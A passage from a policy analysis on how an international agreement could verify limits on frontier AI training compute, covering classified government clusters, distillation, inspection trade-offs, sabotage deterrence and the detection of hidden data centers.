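Scher and colleagues' price for a small cluster works out to about $31,000 per H100, so $800 million would buy about 26,000 of them, close to the 29,000 that the 10²⁶ run needs. The agencies would get fewer because they also have to pay for buildings, and companies can't quickly convert commercial data centers for classified work. The shortage of chips to run ChatGPT is fairly good evidence that nobody was secretly training a frontier model on that cloud at the time, since an agency with a large training cluster would have had enough.

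In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centers for the American government, with construction starting in 2026. The data centers would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, about thirty times the power that the H100 run requires. However, the total includes GovCloud, which serves unclassified work, and Amazon has not said how it will divide the power between GovCloud and the Secret and Top Secret regions. If a tenth of the capacity went to the classified regions and powered Rubin chips, it could run 52,000 of them, enough to reach 10²⁶ in two weeks if they were all used on one model. The services include software for training and customizing models, so customers could do more than inference.

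In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced a more specific plan. They said they would build "AI factories" for the government with 100,000 GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100 and Rubin, for work at Impact Level 6 and above. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes this as part of an expansion by 2 million Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 and 2028. The companies have not announced which of these chips the government will get, or when.

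A hundred thousand chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month even if they were no faster than the H100, and in a week if they were Rubin chips. Rubin chips would reach 10²⁷, the loosest limit in the draft agreements, in about ten weeks. These times assume that all the chips work together on one model, which is unlikely because many agencies will share them and "factories" suggests several sites. But a quarter of the chips would still reach 10²⁶ in four months at H100 speed. Once Amazon has built this capacity, the United States will no longer be able to argue that its classified networks are too small to matter.

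Private firms will hold some of the capacity too. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run an AI cloud inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Amazon has opened a Secret cloud to contractors for their own classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). A state that declared only the chips its agencies own would omit both clouds.

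Less is public about military bases. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Naval Postgraduate School in California has installed an Nvidia DGX GB300 for weather modeling, cybersecurity and other research. Nvidia sells that system as a rack of 72 chips. The school may not use it for classified work, but the installation shows that a military site can acquire a rack of this size as ordinary research equipment.

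The national laboratories, by contrast, already have very large machines. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for classified nuclear weapons simulations, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the laboratory stopped its simulations and used the machine for training at 40 percent utilization, El Capitan could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months. Its designers optimized it for physics, so a training run would probably take longer. A treaty that covered only AI data centers would not cover El Capitan, and few sites would be harder to open to foreign inspectors.

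### Where compute thresholds fail

Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, finds that researchers are beginning to agree that training compute thresholds work as a first screen but not as a complete regulatory regime.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, in four years about 90 Rubin chips will do in 100 days what 7,200 can do in the same time today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A laboratory that found such an improvement on a classified network could keep it secret and train a much stronger model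 within its declared compute, and its rival would see nothing unusual.

An agreement can respond by lowering its limit every year or by restricting research, as the draft treaty does. A lower limit is easier to verify in declared facilities than elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitors in a declared facility watch each chip individually, so they still work when a violation needs fewer chips. But a lower limit costs more to verify because it covers more sites.

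Distillation is another way around the limit. A developer has a strong "teacher" model write training material and trains a smaller "student" model on it. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion. Training the student takes 6 × 10²² operations, well below even the strictest ceiling for new models. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²³ operations, more than three times as many, but all of them are inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that developers can obtain models of comparable capability this way while staying below a threshold.

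An agency that has copied a frontier model onto its classified network can use it as a teacher, training a student model on its outputs. An agreement could add the compute used to generate those outputs to the student's total, or treat any student of an above-threshold model as above the threshold itself. The second rule is stricter and simpler to state, but both require the verifier to know where the training data came from, and the data are often the most closely guarded part of these networks.

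Heavy inference improves results without any training. A user can run the same model a thousand times and keep the best answer, or let it reason for much longer before it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (March 2025) argues that a model below a training threshold might match models above it this way, but also notes that many techniques stopped helping beyond some amount of compute. Developers have since trained models to make use of far longer reasoning, so an agreement should not count on such plateaus. Nvidia also projects that its newer Rubin chips will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Grace Blackwell, so an agency that installed them could multiply its inference in an existing building without drawing more power.

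Adding inference to the limit would work badly, because a small team looking for flaws in a rival's power grid could use much less inference than a million clerks drafting harmless letters. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before models become dangerous through inference alone, partly because controls on inference would have to be more invasive. For a classified network, it may be better to limit the number and speed of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can be set in operations per second instead of total operations. Such a limit would restrict heavy inference without anyone reading the prompts, but it would also restrict harmless work, and states spending billions to end a chip shortage would be slow to accept it.

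The definition of training leaves unclear whether it includes the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, the agency's model learned from all of its 64 million attempts. Suppose it now learns only from the best one in sixteen. Writing the attempts still takes 1.3 × 10²³ operations, but learning from the best ones takes only 2.4 × 10²², so about 84 percent of the work is inference. The run uses a quarter of the draft treaty's 10²³ limit if the rule counts only operations that change parameters, but exceeds the limit by half if the rule also counts the operations used to write the attempts.

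An agreement should therefore count every operation that contributes to a change in the parameters, including attempts the developer discards. The prover would have to record which inference served analysts and which served training, and the verifier would need some way to check that record, because the chips do much the same work in both cases. In halls a state declares as inference only, the parties could forbid any change to the parameters. That rule would not require counting operations, but it would rule out the small fine-tuning jobs on secret data that the Pentagon wants, unless the state moved them to a separate site with its own limit.

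## Why can secrecy defeat an agreement that both sides want?

Secrecy can defeat an agreement even when both states want it and intend to comply, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would also show it where to strike the other.

Rivals can want restraint without trusting each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to superintelligence, illustrates this with a game. Each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone earns only 2 because the leader might still provoke a war or lose control of what it built. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, the chance would have to exceed one half. Verification can provide that confidence, but it cannot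 make states want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* doubts that today's adversaries are seriously open to one even in principle.

### Enough to verify, but still safe to grant

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Rivals could keep the same balance of power for less money if they agreed to arm less, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons also shows how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

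In their model, state B can arm and state A wants to prevent it. In an AI agreement, arming would mean training a model beyond the threshold. In each round, the states divide a fixed amount of value, which stands for whatever they have in dispute. A moves first and either starts a conflict or offers B a share. "Conflict" covers any costly response, including sabotage, sanctions and an arms race. B then decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it chooses whether to try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B something and may fail. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may still detect it, and inspectors make that more likely.

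Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or responds. In a deal, A offers B a better share for as long as it detects no cheating. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, k is its cost, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. N is the value of B's position once B has armed, and P is its value if A punishes B. S is the value the deal saves compared with punishment, and δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. The left side is the most B could lose by cheating, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

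With inspections, A must also prefer the deal to attacking while B is open to them, and B must prefer the deal to expelling the inspectors and arming. If these two alternatives are together worth more than the deal, no offer can satisfy both states.

A small example shows how this can rule out every level of inspection. Suppose the states divide 10 points per round and each round counts 90 percent as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 100 points. If they fight, A gets 55, B gets 40, and the fighting destroys 5. B loses 2 points whenever it tries to arm, and each attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time. If an attempt succeeds, B's position is worth 70. A's spies alone would detect a failed attempt 30 percent of the time.

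A can get 55 by fighting, so it will offer B at most 45. From the next round on, that offer is worth 40.5 to B. Cheating is worth 41.9, because B gives up 2 points for a 20 percent chance at 70, and otherwise gets 40 if A catches it and 45 if A doesn't. B would cheat, so A has no reason to make the offer.

Now suppose that B admits inspectors, and that A learns from the inspections how to attack B. For every 10 percentage points the inspectors add to the chance of detection, 0.4 points of conflict value shift from B to A. The last three columns of the table show what each choice is worth to B.

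| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Most that A can offer B | Comply | Cheat in secret | Expel inspectors and arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 30% | 45 | 40.5 | 41.9 | – |
| Inspections | 50% | 44.2 | 39.8 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Inspections | 80% | 43 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Inspections that reveal half as much | 80% | 44 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 39.4 |

With a 50 percent chance of detection, B still does better by cheating. At 80 percent, B no longer gains from cheating secretly, but A could get 57 points by attacking. That would leave too little for B, so B expels the inspectors. No other level works either, because deterring secret cheating takes at least a 79 percent chance of detection and B can safely allow at most 61 percent.

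In the last row, the inspectors use a method that reveals half as much for the same chance of detection, such as a device that reports only whether the hall trained a model. This makes a deal possible at any level between 74 and 91 percent.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing useful for an attack, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and even if cheating was not certain to be detected. The proof assumes that rounds are short enough for A to respond before B has gained much, which may be less realistic for AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that agreements based on verification alone can look unstable because a state could suddenly defect. Coe and Vaynman also assume that B regains its old security as soon as it expels the inspectors. But the inspectors' knowledge of a floor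 plan stays useful for years, even though their knowledge of which AI model a data hall runs goes out of date quickly.

In the appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman show in a model that a state keeps inspectors out even when everybody already knows it is arming, because inspections would weaken its position in a conflict. An innocent state would also want to avoid that, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. Before the 2003 war, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, but Saddam Hussein feared that the inspections would help his enemies overthrow him.

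The appendix also covers two states that can each arm and inspect. In that case, a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either of them. It would not be enough for the United States to find a safe way to open its data centers if China could not do the same.

### Military and civilian uses of the same technology

Vaynman has since helped extend the theory to dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. A verifier needs more access when these uses are hard to tell apart, which the theory calls low distinguishability. Distinguishability depends on what the technology looks like, how differently armies and companies develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Access also reveals more when the technology has high integration, meaning it is used widely across the armed forces and the economy, because what an inspector learns about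 one use also applies to others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: almost no deals |

Of the 24 weapons technologies in this classification, five have been in the worst category at some point: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only notable agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

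A technology can change category. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missiles. The later work gives more weight to a change in the missiles, which by then stood in hardened silos and no longer looked like space rockets. For AI, this means that a state can make its own compliance easier to see without waiting for its rival's sensors to improve.

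Frontier AI does badly on both measures. Companies and militaries use the same chips, the same training methods and often the same parameters, and a military can acquire a commercial model by copying a file. One model may serve students, banks and an intelligence service, so a flaw that an inspector found could be useful against all of them. The theory therefore predicts that states will be unable to agree on controls for military AI, because inspectors would need to see the systems' inner workings to tell it from civilian AI, and governments would refuse. The suggested alternative is to restrict what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but a rival could then respond only after the damage was done.

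Putting a commercial model on a secret network changes both measures. The guarded building makes the military use easier to recognize, as silos did for missiles, but it also hides whether the chips are training a model or only running one, and a compute threshold depends on that distinction. Integration also rises, even at sites outside the network. Before the Pentagon adopted Claude, a rival who studied its parameters in a commercial data center would mainly have learned a company's secrets. Once the same model, or a close relative, was processing military intelligence, a rival who knew which inputs misled it could have used them against the military. A developer that supplies an intelligence agency therefore gives its government a reason to keep inspectors out of the developer's own buildings.

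An agreement can avoid part of this problem by using a compute threshold that applies equally to military and civilian training. The verifier then needs to know how much compute a site has used for training, but not who the training was for. Coe and Vaynman also find that inspections are safer at sites that hold few other secrets, and at civilian firms rather than military bases. This favors putting the most intrusive checks where companies train models and lighter checks at sites that only run them. The Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data would work against this, because it would put training and military secrets in the same building.

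### When disclosure guides sabotage

MAIM makes the trade-off harsher because states prepare for sabotage all the time, whereas conflict in Coe and Vaynman's model follows a failed deal. A saboteur planning to spoil a training run or cut off a site's cooling would want much of the same information as a verifier.

| What the state discloses | What a verifier can check | What a saboteur can use |
|---|---|---|
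| Location of a data center | Whether the state declared it | Where to strike |
| Number of chips and their connections | How much the site could train | Which connections a training run depends on |
| Records of power and cooling | How hard the chips worked | Which failure would stop them, and when it would do most harm |
| Names of staff | Whether their accounts agree | Whom to bribe or threaten |
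| A model's parameters | Which model the chips ran | How to copy or mislead it |

Some of the leakage is accidental. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who certify the amount of compute in a data center could also learn what security systems it has. Verification might also uncover previously unknown properties of a model, which could help a rival improve its own.

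The inspected state may also be unable to tell whether its rival has misused the information it gained from an inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes covert attacks easier to hide. After an inspection, any failed run would look suspicious, and a government might end the inspections over an ordinary fault.

A plan of the cooling system works just as well against a hall that translates intercepted messages as against a project that breaks the rules, and an enemy preparing for war would have good reason to disable that hall. Supporters of MAIM could reply that vulnerability keeps the peace and that information useful to saboteurs makes deterrence more credible, but that would be true only if the information couldn't be used against projects that followed the rules.

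Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would report only a verdict, so each check would reveal less. The parties would still have to trust the inspectors, and an AI system with access to a classified hall would be a target for spies.

### Attacking the innocent and missing the guilty

A state that judges a rival's classified cluster on incomplete evidence can attack a harmless one or overlook a real violation. Suppose an intelligence agency runs 10,000 chips day and night in a guarded hall closed to inspectors. If the agency is only translating intercepts and a rival sabotages the hall, the agency loses its translations, perhaps during a crisis, and its government has to decide whether the attack was a mistake or the start of a war. But the agency may instead be using most of its "inference" to generate practice attempts for training a new model by reinforcement learning. The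 rival would see the same guarded hall, do nothing, and discover the violation only when the new model was in use.

Better evidence reduces both errors, but how much better it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a verifier watches 100 such clusters, five of which break the rules. Its methods catch 80 percent of violators and raise false alarms for 10 percent of harmless clusters. It would get 13 or 14 alarms, only four of them real. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit nine or ten harmless clusters and still miss one violator.

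If the state considers a missed violation ten times as bad as an attack on a harmless cluster, it should attack when the chance of a violation exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The chance is about 30 percent after an alarm, so the state attacks the clusters with alarms and spares the rest. If it considers a missed violation a hundred times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. A cluster with no alarm still has a 1.2 percent chance of being in violation, so the state would attack all 100 clusters regardless of what the inspections found.

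A ratio of a hundred to one is plausible if, as MAIM assumes, a rival's success would threaten a state's survival. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that immense stakes and uncertainty make deterrence under MAIM volatile. It also argues that sabotage might not reliably stop a rival's progress, which would make attacking less worthwhile. In the example, verification methods that caught 95 percent of violators and raised false alarms over 2 percent of harmless clusters would lower the risk from a cluster with no alarm to about 0.3 percent, and the state would not attack it.

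A state can also respond to an alarm by checking again. A second, independent check as accurate as the first would reduce the number of harmless clusters under suspicion from nine or ten to about one, but it would also clear nearly one of the four violators. The inspected state would have to grant more access just when it fears an attack.

False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. Coe and Vaynman's main model has no false alarms. They say that a modest rate would not change their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state might comply and still be punished.

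### Is restraint impossible?

Secrecy may sometimes keep the peace, because a state that hides its weakness gives its enemies less reason to attack. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. An inspector who visited America's classified cloud in the spring of 2026 would have found agencies without enough modern chips to run the newest ChatGPT. China might have found that reassuring, or it might have seen an opportunity. But secrecy can also be a military weakness. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that extreme security would probably concentrate a project in fewer places, leaving it more exposed to a single attack. Even if secrecy prevents some wars, it leaves rivals without a verified limit on AI.

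A stronger objection to pessimism is that partial verification may be enough. In the earlier example, arming raised the value of B's position to 70 points. If arming raised it only to 60, B would get 40.1 points from cheating and 40.5 from complying, so spying alone would support a deal and neither side would need to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few extra warheads matter less under the limit.

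An AI agreement could use this by setting its limit well below the level that the parties consider dangerous. If danger began at 10²⁶ operations and the limit were 10²⁴, a small violation would gain a state very little. That would help because small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise using methods based on sampling and approximation, as Baker and colleagues note. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years.

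States have accepted deals they could not fully verify. The United States signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles knowing that its inspection rules would let the Soviet Union hide some violations. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible even in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by domestic changes such as a new leader can open the way to an agreement.

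Skeptics reply that detecting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The model supports part of this objection. If A acted on only half of the violations it detected, an 80 percent chance of detection would deter B no more than a 40 percent chance would if A always acted, and in the example B would cheat even under the less revealing inspections. A government that wants verification to work must therefore decide in advance how it will respond to violations, preferably with something milder than sabotage.

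Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: a neutral inspector that reports only whether a state complies, better sensors that work from outside, and more open societies. A neutral inspector helps only if both sides trust it, and the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams in Iraq. Classified networks are closed even in open societies, so better sensors and less revealing inspections are the most promising options for AI.

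The claim that restraint is impossible therefore holds only if the least inspection that would deter cheating exposes more than the inspected state can safely reveal. The theory does not quantify either level for AI. Its forecast concerns military AI in general, whereas a limit on large training runs is narrower and can apply mostly at commercial sites. The forecast is most convincing for a classified hall that trains models on secret data, under a limit so low that a single rack could break it.

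## How much can a rival see from outside?

A rival can use satellite images, power lines and sales records to find most large data centers without their owners' help, but it can seldom learn what the chips inside are computing. To learn that, it usually needs an insider or a stolen file, and governments classify work to guard against both.

| Source | Does a large data center exist? | What is it doing? |
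|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good evidence above about 10 megawatts | Almost nothing |
| Infrared images | Helps to confirm a suspected site | Whether it is running |
| Power lines and cooling | Good evidence, including rough capacity | The most it could do |
| Chip sales and smuggling cases | How many chips a country has, seldom where | Almost nothing |
| Permits and supplier records | Good evidence in open countries, poor for military sites | Sometimes the owner or the type of chip |
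| Hacking and intercepted messages | Sometimes | Good evidence, if spies get inside the network |
| Spies, defectors and whistleblowers | Good evidence | The best evidence, if they had access and are honest |

### Finding the building

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, locates data centers using commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the share at about 15 percent in November 2025, when the database covered 13 sites, all American, compared with 96 sites now. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because the analysts start with the largest sites and have not yet reached many smaller ones. Intelligence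 agencies have presumably found more, because they have spies and better satellites.

Even a nearly complete list could miss a violation. In late 2025 the world's AI chips of all kinds had about as much computing power as 15 million H100s. One percent of that capacity could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

In a satellite image, an AI data center differs from a warehouse in having cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. When Epoch AI's analysts knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The analysts can estimate how much power the chips draw by counting and measuring the cooling fans. Epoch AI reckons these estimates fall within a factor of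 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. But the analysts once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake about a site it can't visit.

Thermal images help establish when a site started operating, but they show only that the chips are giving off heat. Some buildings are also harder to assess from outside than others. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Amazon hosts some of the American intelligence agencies' classified work, though outsiders don't know whether the classified halls use this design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

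How easily a satellite can find a site depends mostly on the site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100s. That threshold rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data center above it and missed all four below it. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with less than about 18,500 square meters of floor space have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-meter data hall stands out. A hall with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

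Satellites in effect detect power and cooling, so more efficient chips let a state hide more compute. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt hall could hold 4,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would reach 10²⁶ operations in about six months with 16-bit arithmetic or six weeks with 8-bit. Chinese chips need more power for the same compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Memphis and the world's largest by compute, is about 1,180. A hidden Chinese site using Huawei's chips would therefore need about two and a half times the power of an American site with the same capacity, which would make it easier to find.

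The Huawei estimate shows that outsiders can measure a site in China, but they have measured few. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 in an earlier version and attributes this to the limits of open sources. In the United States, air-quality permits often list a site's backup generators, and local governments post many of them online. Far less information is public about military sites or sites in other countries.

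Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but that alone does not identify an AI data center because many other facilities use power the same way. American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, and smelters and chemical plants also run day and night. A rival would also need access to the utility's records, and a state can avoid creating any by generating power on site.

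### Counting chips

A rival can count the chips that factories have made and subtract those it can place, instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

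That figure is a rough, loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because no state could easily hide a million H100s in one place. They would draw about 1.4 gigawatts including cooling, roughly as much as the largest known AI data center. The method also identifies chips' owners but not their locations, so a rival that knows Amazon owns a chip still doesn't know whether the chip serves a shop's website or the CIA.

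Smuggling makes the count less reliable. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary. At about $31,000 each, that sum would buy some 80,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in five weeks. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. Records can reveal such diversions, but sometimes only after the chips are gone.

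New chips are easier to control than old ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible at present. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the search for hidden capacity would cover only chips made before it began. China's output would need separate monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. But that could supply many frontier training clusters.

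### How large a site could a state hide, and for how long?

The 10-megawatt limit for satellites assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A determined state could put a hall underground, disguise its cooling or install the chips in an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a rival could not then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be hard to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than published research describes.

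They don't estimate how long such a site would stay hidden, but the time it would need to break a proposed limit can be calculated. A hall with 10,000 H100s could break the strictest limit within days but would need years to reach the loosest. A site ten times as large would reach 10²⁶ operations in a month and 10²⁷ in ten months. So under the strictest limit, a rival would have to find the site before it started running.

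A rival has some time to spot a new data center while it is being built. Companies take up to two years to build the largest AI data centers on empty land, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and satellites can follow the work from the time the ground is cleared. A state that moves chips into an existing building avoids most of this exposure. Sensors can pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions even from an underground data center, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

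An agreement could also make concealment itself a violation. American and Soviet arms treaties from the 1970s onward authorized each side to monitor the other by its own technical means, such as satellites, and forbade interference. An AI agreement could require data centers over a certain size to keep their cooling equipment and substations visible from above. A rival that found a concealed cooling plant would then have evidence of a violation without having to prove what the chips were for.

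### Can deterrence work with this much uncertainty?

MAIM depends on this kind of observation because a state must recognize a dangerous project before it can sabotage it. In a commentary for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot do this reliably, for four reasons.

Arnold's first reason is that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers did on comparable models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Arnold therefore wants states to watch for new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data as well. Second, a breakthrough could develop faster than agencies can understand it. Third, a dozen or more laboratories, many with several sites, are too many to watch closely. Fourth,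 spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods, so observation could start a crisis. A state might also spread false information to make its program look weaker than it is.

Newer evidence supports Arnold's first point. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers used less than the equivalent of eight H100s to find about half of those innovations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations bring their full benefit only at large scale, so a secret research group would eventually want a large cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code on all declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, the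 group could not use its discovery there without exposing it. It could avoid that check by using a classified cluster that no inspector may enter.

In reply to Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's proposals for inspections and communication would reduce it. But a state that adopts MAIM still has to identify its target. Hendrycks and Khoja also contend that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that lax security leaves most laboratories open to capable spies. Their claim about data centers holds for the largest sites, but their claim about spies is weaker because developers and governments have strong reasons to tighten security.

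Their other reply is that a state would confirm its hostile intentions if it hardened its AI program and refused demands for transparency despite rising pressure. Classified networks are a difficult case for this argument because governments routinely guard and isolate them.

Nuclear tests gave observers a clearer signal than AI training runs, which leave no radioactive debris. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that American and British weather aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles after the first Soviet bomb test, and that some senior American officials still doubted the result. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A state with a reasonable suspicion could demand an explanation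 or restrict chip exports at little risk, but it would want much better evidence before it bombed a data center.

### A known building with unknown contents

The National Security Agency's Utah Data Center shows how much outsiders can learn about a building whose existence is public. It opened near Bluffdale in 2014, and anyone can see it in satellite images. Journalists have reported that it has a 65-megawatt power supply, and a local newspaper obtained records of its water use.

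At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 65 megawatts could run about 46,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in nine weeks. But the agency built the site to store and process intercepted communications, long before today's language models, and it may hold few AI chips or none. From outside, a rival can therefore tell only that the site's AI capacity is somewhere between zero and that of a frontier training cluster. If the agency replaced its old servers with AI chips, satellite images might show new cooling equipment. The rival would then know about the upgrade, but not whether the chips were translating intercepts or training a model.

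Large data centers are hard to hide, but that does not answer Arnold's objection at this site. The rival still has to judge the agency's purpose from a building that would look the same in either case.

American analysts face a similar problem in China. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* is a speculative essay about a huge military complex near Beijing. It concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, but adds that a government running a covert program would hide such evidence. By that reasoning, no outside observation could rule out a covert program at the complex, and a Chinese analyst could make the same argument about Utah.

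Spies could settle the question from inside either an AI company or a classified network, and companies are probably easier to infiltrate. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a 2025 finding that security at leading American laboratories was "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". A spy inside a developer might learn which model the company had delivered to an intelligence agency, but not what the agency did with it.

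The agency's own network is harder to reach because it has no connection to the internet, and the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on cables inside the building. A rival could also gain access through equipment suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese factories for important data center components, many of which China could compromise. A state that discovered a compromised component would probably treat it as preparation for sabotage, even if its rival had only wanted to check for a training run.

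### Witnesses with security clearances

People who work at a site can reveal things that satellites can't. Scher compares 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective against covert projects. Baker and colleagues note that states could set up whistleblower programs and interviews without new technology, but that the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

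Classification makes it harder for a rival to learn about violations from insiders. Agencies choose cleared staff partly for their loyalty and investigate their foreign contacts. They also divide the work so that few people see all of it, and a technician who maintains the pumps may not know what the chips are doing. Anyone who passes secrets to a foreign government can go to prison for decades. American law lets intelligence employees report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but it doesn't protect someone who reports a classified violation to a foreign inspector.

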